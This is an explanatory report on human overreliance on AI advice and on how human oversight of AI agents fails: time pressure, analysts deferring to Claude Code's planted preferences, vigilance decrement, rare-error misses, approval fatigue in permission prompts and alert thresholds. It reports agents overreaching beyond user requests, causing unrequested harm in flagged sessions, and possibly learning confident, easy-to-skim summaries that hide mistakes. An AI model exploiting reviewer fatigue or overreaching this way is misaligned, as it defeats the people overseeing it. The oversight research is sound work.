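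Some participants saw the advice with the puzzle, while others had to answer before seeing it and could then change their answer. Half the participants had a timer with a suggested limit of 60 seconds per puzzle, but could continue after it ran out. The score in the table gives full marks for the best medicine and half marks for an acceptable one. Overreliance is how often people gave the AI's answer when that answer was wrong or inferior.

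| | Score | Time per puzzle | Overreliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no timer | 66% | 86 s | – |
| No AI, timer | 51% | 44 s | – |
| Advice first, no timer | 77% | 76 s | 41% |
| Advice first, timer | 74% | 41 s | 59% |
| Answer first, no timer | 79% | 79 s | 36% |
| Answer first, timer | 76% | 55 s | 44% |

When people saw the advice first, the timer raised overreliance by 18 percentage points (p = 0.008). Their average score fell by only three points, because most of the recommendations were good and people who accepted them more readily also finished faster. Some of the bad recommendations were still acceptable and earned half marks. Accepting advice more readily under time pressure is reasonable if an inferior medicine does little harm, but not if a wrong one could kill the patient.

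An earlier experiment by the same researchers, with 159 people, found less evidence that time pressure matters. Each person alternated between five-minute blocks with and without a timer. Overreliance on advice shown first was 56% with the timer and 51% without it, which is not a reliable difference. People who had worked with the timer stayed fast after it was removed. They may have learned a quick way of doing the puzzles and seen no reason to change. A nurse who learns to use an AI tool during busy shifts might also skim its output on quiet ones, although nobody has tested this.

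#### Some people rely on advice much more than others

Swaroop and colleagues divided participants into two equal groups by how often they accepted bad advice. A participant's group in the first ten minutes predicted their group in the last ten, with and without the timer. Participants who accepted bad advice more often also answered faster.

The group that overrelied less scored higher with AI than people without AI, and higher than the AI alone. The other group generally did no better than the AI alone. This is partly circular, since people who accept fewer bad answers will score higher. But the pattern mostly held when the researchers grouped people by their overreliance in the first half of the session and scored them on the second half.

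Personality questionnaires didn't reliably predict who would overrely on AI advice. The strongest hint was that people who rated themselves as performing well under time pressure tended to overrely more, but this narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.051). An employer would therefore learn more by watching how people handle wrong advice than by giving them a personality questionnaire.

### When pressure makes people rely less

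Other experiments have found that time pressure reduces reliance on advice. Rosbach and colleagues cite one study in which people depended on automation more when time was short and another in which they depended on it less. Swaroop and colleagues describe work by Cao and colleagues in which giving people less time before their first answer had no consistent effect on reliance, but giving them less time to reconsider after seeing the advice usually reduced it.

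These results make sense if people under pressure take the quickest option, which is to keep their answer once they have one. An interface that collects people's answers before showing the advice could therefore turn overreliance into underreliance if it then gives them only a few seconds to consider the advice.

Pressure can also make people worse at telling good advice from bad. In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024), time pressure made people with a wrong first answer less likely to switch to correct advice, and people with a right first answer less likely to resist wrong advice. It also lowered overall accuracy. The researchers conclude that stressed participants relied on the AI more. Less careful checking explains both declines better, because greater reliance alone would have led more people to switch to correct advice.

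The same researchers also put people under pressure by making them risk losing money. These participants spent 40% longer on their first answer and 10% longer considering the advice, but they still used the advice slightly less well than people without this pressure. The risk of losing money can apparently make people slower without making them better at judging advice.

### Testing people and AI together

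People respond differently to good and bad advice, so a test of an AI system has to include bad advice. Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods, engineers at Ohio State University, use joint activity testing, which measures how well people and an AI system perform together across cases where the AI does well, moderately and badly. They applied it to nursing in *Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings*.

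The participants were 450 nursing students, mostly undergraduates, and 12 licensed nurses. Each reviewed ten historical patient cases as if monitoring the patients remotely, and rated from 0 to 10 how concerned they were that the patient would soon need emergency care. Good performance meant high concern for patients who would soon need emergency care and low concern for those who wouldn't. Participants always saw the patient's details, vital signs and laboratory results. Depending on the experimental condition, they also saw an AI prediction as a percentage, AI notes marking the relevant data, both, or neither.

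According to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), accurate predictions improved participants' performance by 50 to 60%. When the algorithm was most wrong, performance fell by more than 100%. This can happen if people become more worried about stable patients than about those in danger. For example, if they normally rated their concern at 7 for emergencies and 4 for stable patients, the gap would be 3 points. If misleading predictions changed those ratings to 4.5 for emergencies and 5 for stable patients, the gap would be −0.5, a fall of 117%.

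#### What an average hides

Suppose predictions are accurate in 95 cases out of 100 and badly wrong in the other five. If performance improves by 55% in the accurate cases and falls by 110% in the others, the average change is

0.95 × 55 − 0.05 × 110 = +47%

A hospital that looked only at this average would be pleased with the AI. On the same figures, the average would show no harm until the AI misled staff in a third of all cases. The average also gives every case equal weight, although one missed emergency may matter more than a dozen unnecessary visits to stable patients. Morey and colleagues warn in *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers) that average gains can mask rare but severe failures.

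An AI's accuracy alone doesn't show whether people will catch its mistakes. Two systems might each be right 95% of the time, but one might make mistakes that nurses notice at once while the other makes plausible ones that nurses follow. Joint activity testing would distinguish them by plotting people's performance against the AI's performance for each case, with a line for people working without AI. If performance with the AI drops far below that line whenever the AI is wrong, people are following the AI rather than checking it. If performance stays close to the line, they are catching most of the mistakes.

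Morey and colleagues propose this as a minimum requirement before a safety-critical system goes into use. They also want an AI system to show people how it doesn't match the real situation, even when it can't detect the mismatch itself. For example, a display could list the readings behind a prediction, so that a nurse would see that one came from a sensor that had fallen off.

Most participants in the experiment were students, and the 12 nurses were too few to estimate separately how experienced staff would respond. The researchers didn't vary time pressure, and participants couldn't examine the patient, as a nurse at the bedside could. But tests of this kind are still rare in nursing. *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work*, a 2026 review, found 13 reports on AI systems that act with some independence, and only two had evaluated nurses working with AI in live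 use.

### When no answer is wrong

Many decisions have more than one defensible answer. Researchers can't measure overreliance on AI advice for these decisions, but they can measure deference, which is how often people choose the option the AI favours. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) summarises a randomised trial that measured deference among 50 professional analysts. Anthropic used one of its own Claude models in the trial.

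The analysts had to assess whether an advice programme had helped the members of a fictional farming cooperative, and then recommend expanding or ending it. They analysed the data with Claude Code, an AI agent that writes and runs programs. They made four choices about method, each between two reasonable options. For example, they could measure productivity as yield per hectare or yield relative to operating costs, and include all the cooperative's farms or only those enrolled in the programme.

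For each choice, a random draw decided which option the agent would favor, and the analysts didn't know this. According to KIberblick's German news report *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), the agent had hidden instructions to argue honestly for its side, never falsify data, and change its mind if the data clearly pointed the other way.

Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin report in *Who's Aligned to Whom?* that analysts sided with the agent 86% of the time across four choices, compared with an expected 50% if the agent had no influence. Analysts were about 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option when the agent favored it (86%) than when it didn't (14%).

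Among analysts who had already taken a side, those whose agent then disagreed with them were 53 percentage points more likely to switch than those whose agent agreed.

A fifth random draw set the agent's preference for the final recommendation, but that preference had no statistically reliable effect. The agent influenced the recommendation mainly through the choices that led up to it. In an exploratory analysis, its four earlier preferences alone predicted 82% of the recommendations, whereas always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time.

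#### Deference that people don't report

Afterwards, more than half the analysts rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. They remembered most of their decisions accurately, so they hadn't simply lost track of what they had done. Turner (2026) concludes in *AI advice and expert judgment* that asking people how much they relied on AI does not fully measure its influence.

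The analysts did not necessarily make mistakes. Both options were defensible, so a careful analyst with no strong preference could reasonably let the agent choose. The agent was also useful. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives a median time of 65 minutes for analyses with AI and 90 minutes for those without. Serious flaws in method or code appeared in 6% of the analyses with AI and 55% of those without. People who see an agent do the technical work well may also trust its choices between defensible options.

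The risk is greater when many teams use the same agent. If one model determined most of the choices ten analysts made, their agreement provides little more evidence than one analyst's conclusion would, even though it seems strong.

The trial can't show how time pressure affects deference, because the researchers randomised the agent's preferences, not the deadline. It does show that people can defer heavily when they have about an hour to work. A tighter deadline might increase deference further, but at 86% it had little room to rise. KIberblick also reports that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. This is a weakness, but it is unlikely to account for such a large effect.

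### Answering before seeing the advice

Making people answer before they see the AI's recommendation is the best-studied way to reduce overreliance. In the puzzle experiment with a timer, it cut overreliance from 59% to 44% and added 14 seconds to each decision. The AI's recommendation was wrong or inferior in 40% of cases, so over 100 decisions people accepted roughly six fewer bad recommendations and spent 23 more minutes. That is about four minutes for each bad recommendation avoided, which would be much easier to justify for a cancer diagnosis than for sorting email.

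Without the timer, the benefit was smaller and not reliable (36% against 41%). The measure therefore worked best when people were in a hurry and had the least time for it.

Answering first also adds to workload, because the person has to solve the whole problem before getting any help. She may then pay less attention to the advice because she has already put effort into her own answer. Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke also object, in *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?*, that even after answering, she still has to work backwards from the AI's output to make sense of a conclusion it reached separately. They have no data of their own, but the Anthropic trial gives their concern some support, since analysts who already had a view often gave it up when the agent disagreed. However, the trial didn't randomly assign people to take a position first,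 so it doesn't measure how much protection answering first would give.

### Explanations

An explanation should reduce overreliance if people use it to check the advice, but they often take its mere presence as a sign that the system is competent. In the nursing experiment, the AI's notes on the patient data had very little influence. Participants followed the percentage, shown as a solid red bar, even when the notes didn't support it. Ohio State University concludes that explanations did not consistently offset the harm from poor AI performance.

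Explanations helped in a Microsoft trial of an AI agent that sorts emails reported as possible phishing attacks. Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, found that analysts using the agent identified up to 6.5 times as many real attacks per minute as a control group, and their verdicts were 77% more accurate. The agent's explanations contributed significantly to the efficiency gain, as did its placing of the most likely attacks at the front of the queue. Microsoft was testing its own product, and a gain in overall accuracy doesn't show how analysts responded when the agent was wrong.

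An explanation is probably most useful when checking it is much quicker than doing the task again. An analyst can see in a second or two whether a sender's address really is misspelt. A nurse can just as easily confirm that a patient's breathing rate has risen, but she still has to decide what the rise means, and she can take an answer from the percentage next to the note. Explanations also take time to read. In the puzzle experiment, every recommendation came with a reason that people could verify, but under the timer they still accepted 59% of the bad recommendations.

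### Confidence displays

A confidence display shows the AI system's estimate of how likely its answer is to be right. In principle this is the quickest remedy, because a person can read a number in a moment and use it to choose which answers most need checking. Suppose 10 of 100 recommendations are wrong, and the system marks 20 as uncertain, including 7 of the wrong ones. Checking only those 20 at four minutes each takes 80 minutes, while checking all 100 takes 400. But the other three wrong recommendations are unmarked, so a busy person will probably accept them.

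A confidence display helps people catch the mistakes a system makes with low confidence, but makes its other mistakes harder to catch. Yunfeng Zhang and colleagues found in 2020 that showing a model's confidence helped people judge when to trust it but wasn't enough to improve their decisions. In the nursing experiment, the red bar was a single prominent number that outweighed everything else on the screen. It showed the chance of an emergency, not the algorithm's confidence in its prediction, but a confidence display could have a similar effect.

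AI advice can also raise people's own confidence. The pathologists' average confidence rose from 3.30 to 3.64 out of 5 when they had AI estimates, and higher confidence while using the AI went with greater reliance on it. Designers should therefore test whether a confidence display helps users catch more mistakes, since it may only make them feel better informed.

### Prompts to think

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested short questions that people had to answer before they could review an AI draft. The 214 participants completed writing tasks with an AI system that first produced a plan. Some had to identify assumptions behind the plan, some had to consider how the result would change if a key step were different, some did both, and some got no questions.

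The questions about assumptions reduced overreliance the most and didn't increase cognitive load. Asking both kinds of question was no better and may have been worse. But participants thought the what-if questions were more helpful, so a company that chose between the designs by asking users would probably have picked the less effective one.

Questions about assumptions may work because they draw attention to something specific that could be wrong. For example, an AI system that plans to summarise customer reviews may have assumed that the reader wants equal coverage of complaints and praise. Someone who notices this can correct the plan before reading a long draft. The questions still take time to answer, even if they don't feel like extra work, and writing tasks are less urgent than work on a hospital ward.

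Anthropic's researchers suggest that an agent could ask for the user's view first or present the strongest arguments for both options. Holmberg and colleagues discuss a similar design in which the AI gives evidence for and against each possibility without recommending one. This prevents the user from simply accepting an answer, but she has more to read and has to make the decision herself. The design is much better suited to choosing between two statistical methods than to treating a patient who needs care within minutes.

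### Using a remedy only where it helps

Few people have time to answer before seeing the AI's advice, or to respond to a prompt, on every decision. Swaroop and colleagues studied whether a system could use these steps only for the people and cases that need them. Some participants received a random mix of puzzles with advice shown first, advice shown after they answered, and no advice. Under the timer, people who tended to overrely on the AI scored 55% on hard puzzles when they saw the advice first and 70% when they answered first. On easy puzzles, answering first only slowed them down. People who overrelied less did about as well either way on hard puzzles and were faster when they saw the advice first.

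This pattern comes from an exploratory analysis, so a new experiment needs to confirm it. To apply the finding, a hospital would have to identify which staff overrely on the AI, most likely by inserting known errors into simulated cases, and which patients are hard for the AI. It would also have to explain to some nurses why they must answer first when their colleagues don't have to.

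## Why people miss rare errors when they monitor or approve AI actions

In most of the experiments on AI advice, the AI was wrong in a fifth of cases or more. AI systems used at work may be wrong far less often, so a supervisor can see hundreds of good outputs before a bad one. Some supervisors monitor a running system and step in if something goes wrong, while others approve each action before the system takes it. In both jobs, people tend to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, for several reasons.

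### Watching for hours

In 1943 the Royal Air Force commissioned the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study why its radar operators were missing German submarines, according to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*. Mackworth built a simple imitation of the job. A pointer moved round a blank clock face in small steps, about one a second. Twelve times in each half hour, it jumped two steps instead of one. Participants watched for two hours and pressed a key whenever they saw a double jump.

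People who watched a clock pointer for two hours missed about 16% of its rare double jumps in the first half hour and 26 to 28% in each later half hour. This decline in detecting rare signals during a watch is called the **vigilance decrement**. People who alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest kept up their early performance, and the RAF shortened its operators' watches.

Rotating staff is the oldest remedy, and good evidence supports it for continuous watching. But it requires a second person, and each handover reduces situation awareness somewhat, because a nurse who takes over a bank of monitors at 2:30, for example, hasn't seen what happened at 2:10.

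Researchers still disagree about why detection gets worse over time. *The vigilance decrement*, a 2025 review, finds little dispute about what vigilance is but no agreement on how changes in it affect detection. *An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios* describes one family of theories in which watching is demanding and uses up a limited supply of attention, so rest should help. In rival theories, the work is so dull that the mind wanders, so more varied work should help. The size and speed of the decline also depend on the task, so half an hour is not a universal limit.

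Requiring a person's approval before the AI system acts removes part of this problem, because the system waits for a response. The person can't miss the request the way a radar operator can miss a blip, but they can approve it without reading it.

### Looking for something that is hardly ever there

People are more likely to miss a target when targets are rare, even at the start of a session. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to look for tools in cluttered images that resembled X-rays of luggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when only one in a hundred did. People who rarely found anything also gave up searching sooner.

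Experts also miss rare errors. In 2013 Karla Evans and colleagues inserted mammograms from women with cancer into the ordinary workload of a breast-screening practice, where cancer is rare. The radiologists missed 30% of these cancers, compared with 12% in a test where half the cases had cancer. A test with many errors can therefore greatly overestimate how well a supervisor will catch errors at work.

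Missing more of the rare targets doesn't necessarily mean seeing less well. *Beyond detection rate*, a 2025 paper, recommends signal detection theory, which separates a person's ability to tell signals from everything else (sensitivity) from how readily she reports a signal (response bias). Someone who wants to keep the total cost of her mistakes down should stop an action when

evidence of danger > ((1 − p) ÷ p) × (cost of a needless stop ÷ cost of a miss)

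Here p is the share of actions that are dangerous. The evidence of danger is how many times more likely the details on the screen are if the action is dangerous than if it is safe. Suppose the average dangerous action looks two standard deviations more alarming than the average safe one, and both kinds of mistake are equally bad.

| Share of actions that are dangerous | Evidence needed to stop one | Dangerous actions stopped | Safe actions stopped |
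|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 84% | 16% |
| 10% | 9 | 46% | 2% |
| 1% | 99 | 10% | 0.05% |

The reviewer is equally able in all three rows, and in each row she makes as few mistakes as possible. When danger is rare, she does this by letting most dangerous actions through. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a needless stop, that offsets the rarity of danger when only 1% of actions are dangerous, and she should stop 84% of the dangerous ones. But a programmer loses time immediately when she stops an action needlessly, while a miss may harm somebody else next month. She may therefore behave as if the two were about equally bad.

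#### Planting test cases

Organizations can make errors less rare by planting some. Airports do this by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of real bags and telling the screener afterwards. Planted errors also let organizations measure the detection rate, which they can't learn from ordinary work because errors that everyone missed aren't counted.

If one real request in 1,000 is dangerous, a designer has to add about 110 fake dangerous requests to raise the share to 10%. The reviewer then has 11% more requests to read, and Wolfe's figures suggest she would still miss about one in six dangerous ones. It takes less work to give reviewers a short burst of frequent targets with immediate feedback before the real work, which reduced misses in later experiments by Wolfe's group.

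A team that only wants to measure its detection rate needs fewer planted errors. If it catches 100 of 200, its detection rate is 50%, plus or minus seven percentage points. With 20 planted errors the margin is 22 points, which is too wide for judging one person. Planted errors also have to look like real ones, or reviewers will learn to spot them.

People can sometimes catch their own slips. Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff found in 2007 that misses of rare targets largely disappeared when participants could go back and correct their last answer, since many had pressed "nothing there" out of habit. This option helped less in later experiments with harder images. Delaying each approved action by only a few seconds would give reviewers the same chance to correct a mistake.

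### Relying on a system that keeps working

The next cause is complacency, which means checking an automated system less than its failures warrant. In the standard experiment, by Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh in 1993, people did three jobs at once in a simple flight simulator. They kept a target centred and managed the fuel by hand, and they were supposed to notice and fix the engine faults that an automatic system sometimes missed.

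For some participants, the automation caught the same share of faults throughout. For others, it switched between catching more and fewer faults every ten minutes. Participants noticed only about 33% of the automation's failures when its performance was steady but 82% when it varied, since the variation kept giving them reasons to check.

When people had nothing to do except watch the engine display, they caught nearly all the failures. Complacency in this experiment mostly reflected how people divided their attention when they had other work, as nurses and programmers nearly always do. The psychologist Neville Moray later objected to the word "complacency". Someone who divides her attention as well as possible will still miss some failures, so a miss doesn't prove that she checked too little. To show that she did, a researcher has to compare how often she checked with how often she should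 have.

In a 1996 simulator study, Parasuraman and others gave the engine task back to people for ten minutes in the middle of a session. Afterwards, people noticed more of the automation's failures. A hospital could similarly have staff assess some patients themselves each shift before they see a risk score. The simulator session lasted under two hours, so the study doesn't show how often staff would need to do this over a year.

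### Losing the picture and the skill

Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" describes how automation affects operators over months and years. Designers who consider operators unreliable automate what they can and leave them the rest, which is usually the hardest part. Operators also have to monitor the automation, although vigilance research had already shown that people do this badly. When the automation fails, operators have to take over using skills they no longer practise. If designers chose a computer because it makes better decisions than operators do, operators can hardly tell in real time whether a particular decision is right.

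In a 1995 experiment by Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris, people made navigation decisions with an expert system whose role ranged from none to making every decision. When the system failed and they had to decide alone, those who had worked with full automation took longer over their first decisions than those who had worked by hand. They had perceived the facts about as well as the manual group but understood them less well. People lost less situation awareness when the system had left part of the decision to them. Requiring approval before an AI acts might protect situation awareness for the same reason, but only if the reviewer carefully considers what she approves.

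Loss of skill takes longer to measure. In a 2025 study of four Polish clinics, endoscopists found precancerous growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies done without AI before the clinics introduced an AI detection system, and in 22.4% of those done without it a few months afterward. The study was observational, so differences between the patients or a heavier caseload could explain some of the fall. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator, switching off the automation in stages. The pilots' hand-flying was a little rusty but mostly sound. They had more trouble keeping track of where they were and what to do next. Thinking skills may therefore fade sooner than manual ones, which is a concern for people who supervise AI decisions.

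Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, and sum it up as "oversight degrades the overseer". They add that people who learn a job with an agent from the start may never acquire the skill to supervise it. The paper is a position paper and reports no new experiments.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest regular practice without AI, which the colonoscopy and pilot studies both support indirectly. When AI improves the work, however, this practice lowers its quality. If endoscopists find more growths with the system, for example, patients examined on practice days get slightly worse care. Simulators and old cases avoid this problem, but they lack the pressure of real work. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest breaks, rotation and planted errors, and using missed planted errors to decide when someone needs a break or retraining.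 They concede that this is workplace surveillance, which an employer could use for other purposes. A reviewer who expects the results to affect her pay may start refusing anything doubtful.

### Can a better AI system have a worse supervisor?

As an AI system improves, its errors become rarer, and its supervisor has less reason to look for them and less practice correcting them. All of these changes lower the share of errors she catches. Whether the system and supervisor together perform worse depends on how many errors remain for her to miss. The figures below are invented.

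| Per 1,000 actions | Old system | Better system | Best system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors | 100 | 30 | 10 |
| Detection rate | 80% | 30% | 20% |
| Errors the person catches | 80 | 9 | 2 |
| Errors that get through | 20 | 21 | 8 |

The better system makes fewer than a third as many errors as the old one, but slightly more errors get through. Far fewer get through with the best system, even though its supervisor is the least effective of the three. An improved system can let more errors through than its predecessor only if people were catching a larger share of the old system's errors than the improvement removed. People were catching 80% of the old system's errors. The better system removed 70% and the best system removed 90%, so only the better system could let more through. The bottom row also depends on the errors staying equally serious, which they may not, since the easy cases are usually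 fixed first.

Strong evidence shows that people detect a smaller share of errors when errors are rarer. The 1993 complacency experiment is weaker support because it mainly compared automation whose reliability stayed constant with automation whose reliability changed. A follow-up by Parasuraman's group compared different levels of reliability and found that people noticed a smaller share of failures when the automation was more reliable. In 2014 Linda Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments on a separate question, how much of a task designers automate. Automating more of the task improved routine performance but worsened performance when the automation failed, especially when the automation chose actions as well as analysing information.

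Most of these experiments used students and simple tasks. Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning looked for the same trade-off among licensed operators in realistic nuclear control-room simulations and did not find it. Trained crews who expect to deal with failures may keep more of their understanding than students do. So in many jobs, people probably do become less reliable supervisors as an AI system becomes more reliable, but training can reduce the effect, and the number of uncaught errors will often still fall.

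### One dangerous command among many safe ones

AI coding agents provide the largest recent test. By default, Claude Code asked users before running a command or modifying a file. In March, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) warned that approving so many requests leads to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. In August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announced that Claude Code would no longer ask most subscribers each time by default, and cited a trial with 1,053 paid testers.

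According to 华尔街见闻's *Claude Code倒计时5天默认自动模式，多花的钱A社自己掏*, a Chinese news report, the testers did coding tasks in a purpose-built environment. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the research company recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command didn't run even if the tester approved it.

Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, stopped the command. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automatic check stopped 89% of the same commands. It missed only six of those that testers stopped.

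The fall in detection from 17% to 5% looks like a vigilance decrement, but part of it may reflect which testers reached 50 prompts. People who approve everything quickly probably get through more prompts, so careless testers may have been overrepresented in that group. Fatigue within the session can't explain most of the misses, because 83% of testers would still have let the command through if all of them had done as well as the early ones. The testers probably brought the habit of approving with them, or never expected to find anything dangerous. Even if breaks and rotation kept everyone fresh, they would raise the detection rate in this setting by only a few percentage points.

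#### What the test setting changes

The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but not on what, which may have made them more careful than usual. But they were probably less careful because the files weren't their own, a mistake would have no consequences for them, and they had a task to finish. The 13.6% therefore measures what these testers did precisely, with a sampling error of about two percentage points either way, but it is an uncertain guide to what programmers do with their own work. It also doesn't show whether a tester skipped the prompt, read it without seeing the danger, or saw the danger and didn't care. A better display could help testers who read the prompt and missed the danger, but it wouldn't do much for those who didn't care.

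The trial shows that a prompt doesn't guarantee a check, at least for people like its participants. A real employee can also be tired, in a hurry and working in somebody else's code. In May and June 2026, Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. In 6.3% of the flagged sessions where users approved actions by hand, the agent still caused harm that the user hadn't clearly asked for and that was at least as serious as deleting records from a live database. Flagged sessions are riskier than most, so this figure doesn't show how often such harm happens in general. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to show that manual approval works badly. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, wants more independent confirmation of its security claims but accepts that confirmation fatigue is real.

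#### The 97% approval rate

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, up from the 93% that Anthropic gave in March. The approval rate alone is very weak evidence of approval fatigue, though it is often the first number cited. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of them, and someone who never reads anything approves 100%. A better way to distinguish the two is to plant a dangerous command and see whether the reviewer approves it.

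When Claude Code presents a plan for a whole task, users reject it 39% of the time, so the people who get permission prompts evidently can engage with what an agent proposes. A plan comes once, before the work begins, and concerns what the user wants, which she knows. A permission prompt interrupts her for approval of a line of code that she may not understand.

Reviewing plans is therefore a promising remedy, but the 39% rejection rate doesn't measure how often people catch dangerous steps. Most rejections probably mean the user wanted something done differently, and nobody has tested detection by planting dangerous steps in plans. A plan may also leave out the command that later does the damage. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do. A reviewer may accept the agent's debatable choices along with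 the plan, as the analysts did in Anthropic's trial on judgement calls. So plan review can replace many routine prompts, but irreversible steps still need a check when they happen.

### How programmers describe their own approvals

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 more, of whom 107 answered questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them, and 20.6% said they approved by default. Some (33.6%) said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that having to click something "every 10 seconds" defeated the purpose of using an agent.

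The 47.7% figure looks optimistic compared with the trial, though these were different people and they were asked about their general habits. Of these respondents, 76.6% said they checked requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully than other requests, and 82.2% said they were more willing to grant permission in an isolated environment. Anthropic's testers may have thought of their own environment as isolated.

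Some people turn the prompts off altogether. According to 华尔街见闻's figures from Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions began with permission checks turned off. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, analysed 290 public reports of agents misusing files and traced 105 partly to user review. In 80 of these, the user had approved everything in advance. In 31, the prompt gave too little information for a sensible decision. A request to run a setup script, for example, looks routine whatever the script contains. People mostly report cases that went wrong, so these counts don't measure the risk of turning prompts off, but they show that a burdensome safeguard can end up giving no protection.

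Salerno and colleagues warn designers not to treat repeated approvals as a settled preference, because the approvals may only reflect fatigue. Mitchell and colleagues describe a worse possibility, in which developers train agents on users' approvals, tired users reward confident summaries that are easy to skim, and later users find the agent's mistakes even harder to spot. They have no data showing that this has happened.

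### Asking less often

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that the practice of having people approve every AI action is already under strain. Microsoft has argued for sending people only the high-impact or uncertain actions. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) finds, in a model where the reviewer tires, that asking her to review more actions can make the system less safe.

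Suppose an agent takes 500 actions in a day, ten of them dangerous. A reviewer who sees all 500 and stops 14% of the dangerous ones prevents 1.4 of them. If software sends her only the 50 riskiest actions, including seven of the dangerous ones, she still prevents 1.4 if she stops 20% of those seven, and 3.5 if she stops half. The other three dangerous actions run unreviewed. Asking for approval less often therefore helps only if the software selects the dangerous actions and the reviewer uses the time she saves to examine each action more carefully.

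In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an imaginary assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions were overreach, meaning that they went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 lounge pass.

| Arrangement | Average prompts | Overreach blocked |
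|---|---|---|
| Person approves every action | 18.0 | 60% |
| AI model clears eight actions, person decides the rest | 10.0 | 54% |
| Person sets rules in advance (allow, ask or never) | 10.9 | 40% |

Seven of the 10 prompts in the second arrangement concerned overreach, compared with seven of the 18 in the first, yet people blocked no more of it. Based on the rarity experiments, they should have blocked more. Eighteen prompts may be too few to tire anyone, so the experiment could hardly show the main benefit of asking less often, which is less fatigue. Overreach was also common in every arrangement, and some of it looked helpful. When the assistant asked to phone the airport to confirm the flight, 88% of the people who had to review every action allowed it.

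Rules did worst because people mostly put off deciding. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the overreach actions they were asked about. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead, people had approved 133 when asked. The comparison is slightly weaker because Yan added participants to this group after the initial random assignment.

In Yan's study, people who were asked to approve every action blocked 60% of the overreaching ones, while Anthropic's testers stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands. Much of the gap may be because dangerous commands were rarer in Anthropic's test, but Yan's prompts also described each action in plain language, and supervising was the participants' only job.

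### Asking better questions

People cannot recognise some dangerous actions from the approval prompt. For example, an agent might ask to send a file called report.csv to an auditor whom the user has approved. The request doesn't show that the agent built the file from raw invoices, even though the user had said to send only totals. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) compared four prompts that gave progressively more help with cases like this. Eighty volunteers each made 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe requests.

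| What the prompt contained | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time | Workload (NASA-TLX) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55% | 92% | 16 s | 27 |
| Exact command details | 43% | 90% | 23 s | 32 |
| Details, the user's original limits and a log of earlier steps | 33% | 88% | 39 s | 44 |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24% | 86% | 33 s | 43 |

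More information helped people refuse unsafe requests, but took them more time and effort. Organising the facts around the consequence may have helped further, but this is uncertain because the adjusted difference between the last two rows was a fall of 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a fall of 19.7 to a rise of 3.8. When the danger depended on several earlier steps, people approved seven of 30 unsafe requests with both designs.

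Half the requests were unsafe, so these people had good reason to read closely. The best prompt took 17 seconds longer per request than the short one and stopped an extra 31 of every 100 unsafe requests. Suppose it helped just as much when unsafe requests are rare. At a rate of one unsafe request in 1,000, a reviewer would still spend about 15 extra hours for each additional one she stopped, compared with about 18 minutes at a rate of one in 20.

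Detailed prompts therefore make sense only after something else has removed most of the safe requests. Spending an extra 17 seconds on each action takes a reviewer less than six minutes a day if she sees 20 risky actions, but well over two hours if she sees 500.

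## How many alerts and AI systems one person can handle

Designers largely decide in advance how many alerts a person will receive. Most AI alerting systems score each case and alert someone when the score passes a threshold. A lower threshold catches more true events but also produces more false alarms, which take someone's time to handle.

### Setting the threshold

Suppose an AI system screens 1,000 cases a day, and 2% of them are true events. The system catches 80% of the true events (its sensitivity) and raises a false alarm in 10% of the other cases.

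true alerts = 1,000 × 0.02 × 0.80 = 16

false alerts = 1,000 × 0.98 × 0.10 = 98

Staff receive 114 alerts, of which 14% are true. This share is the **positive predictive value**. In general:

positive predictive value = (p × sensitivity) ÷ (p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × false alarm rate)

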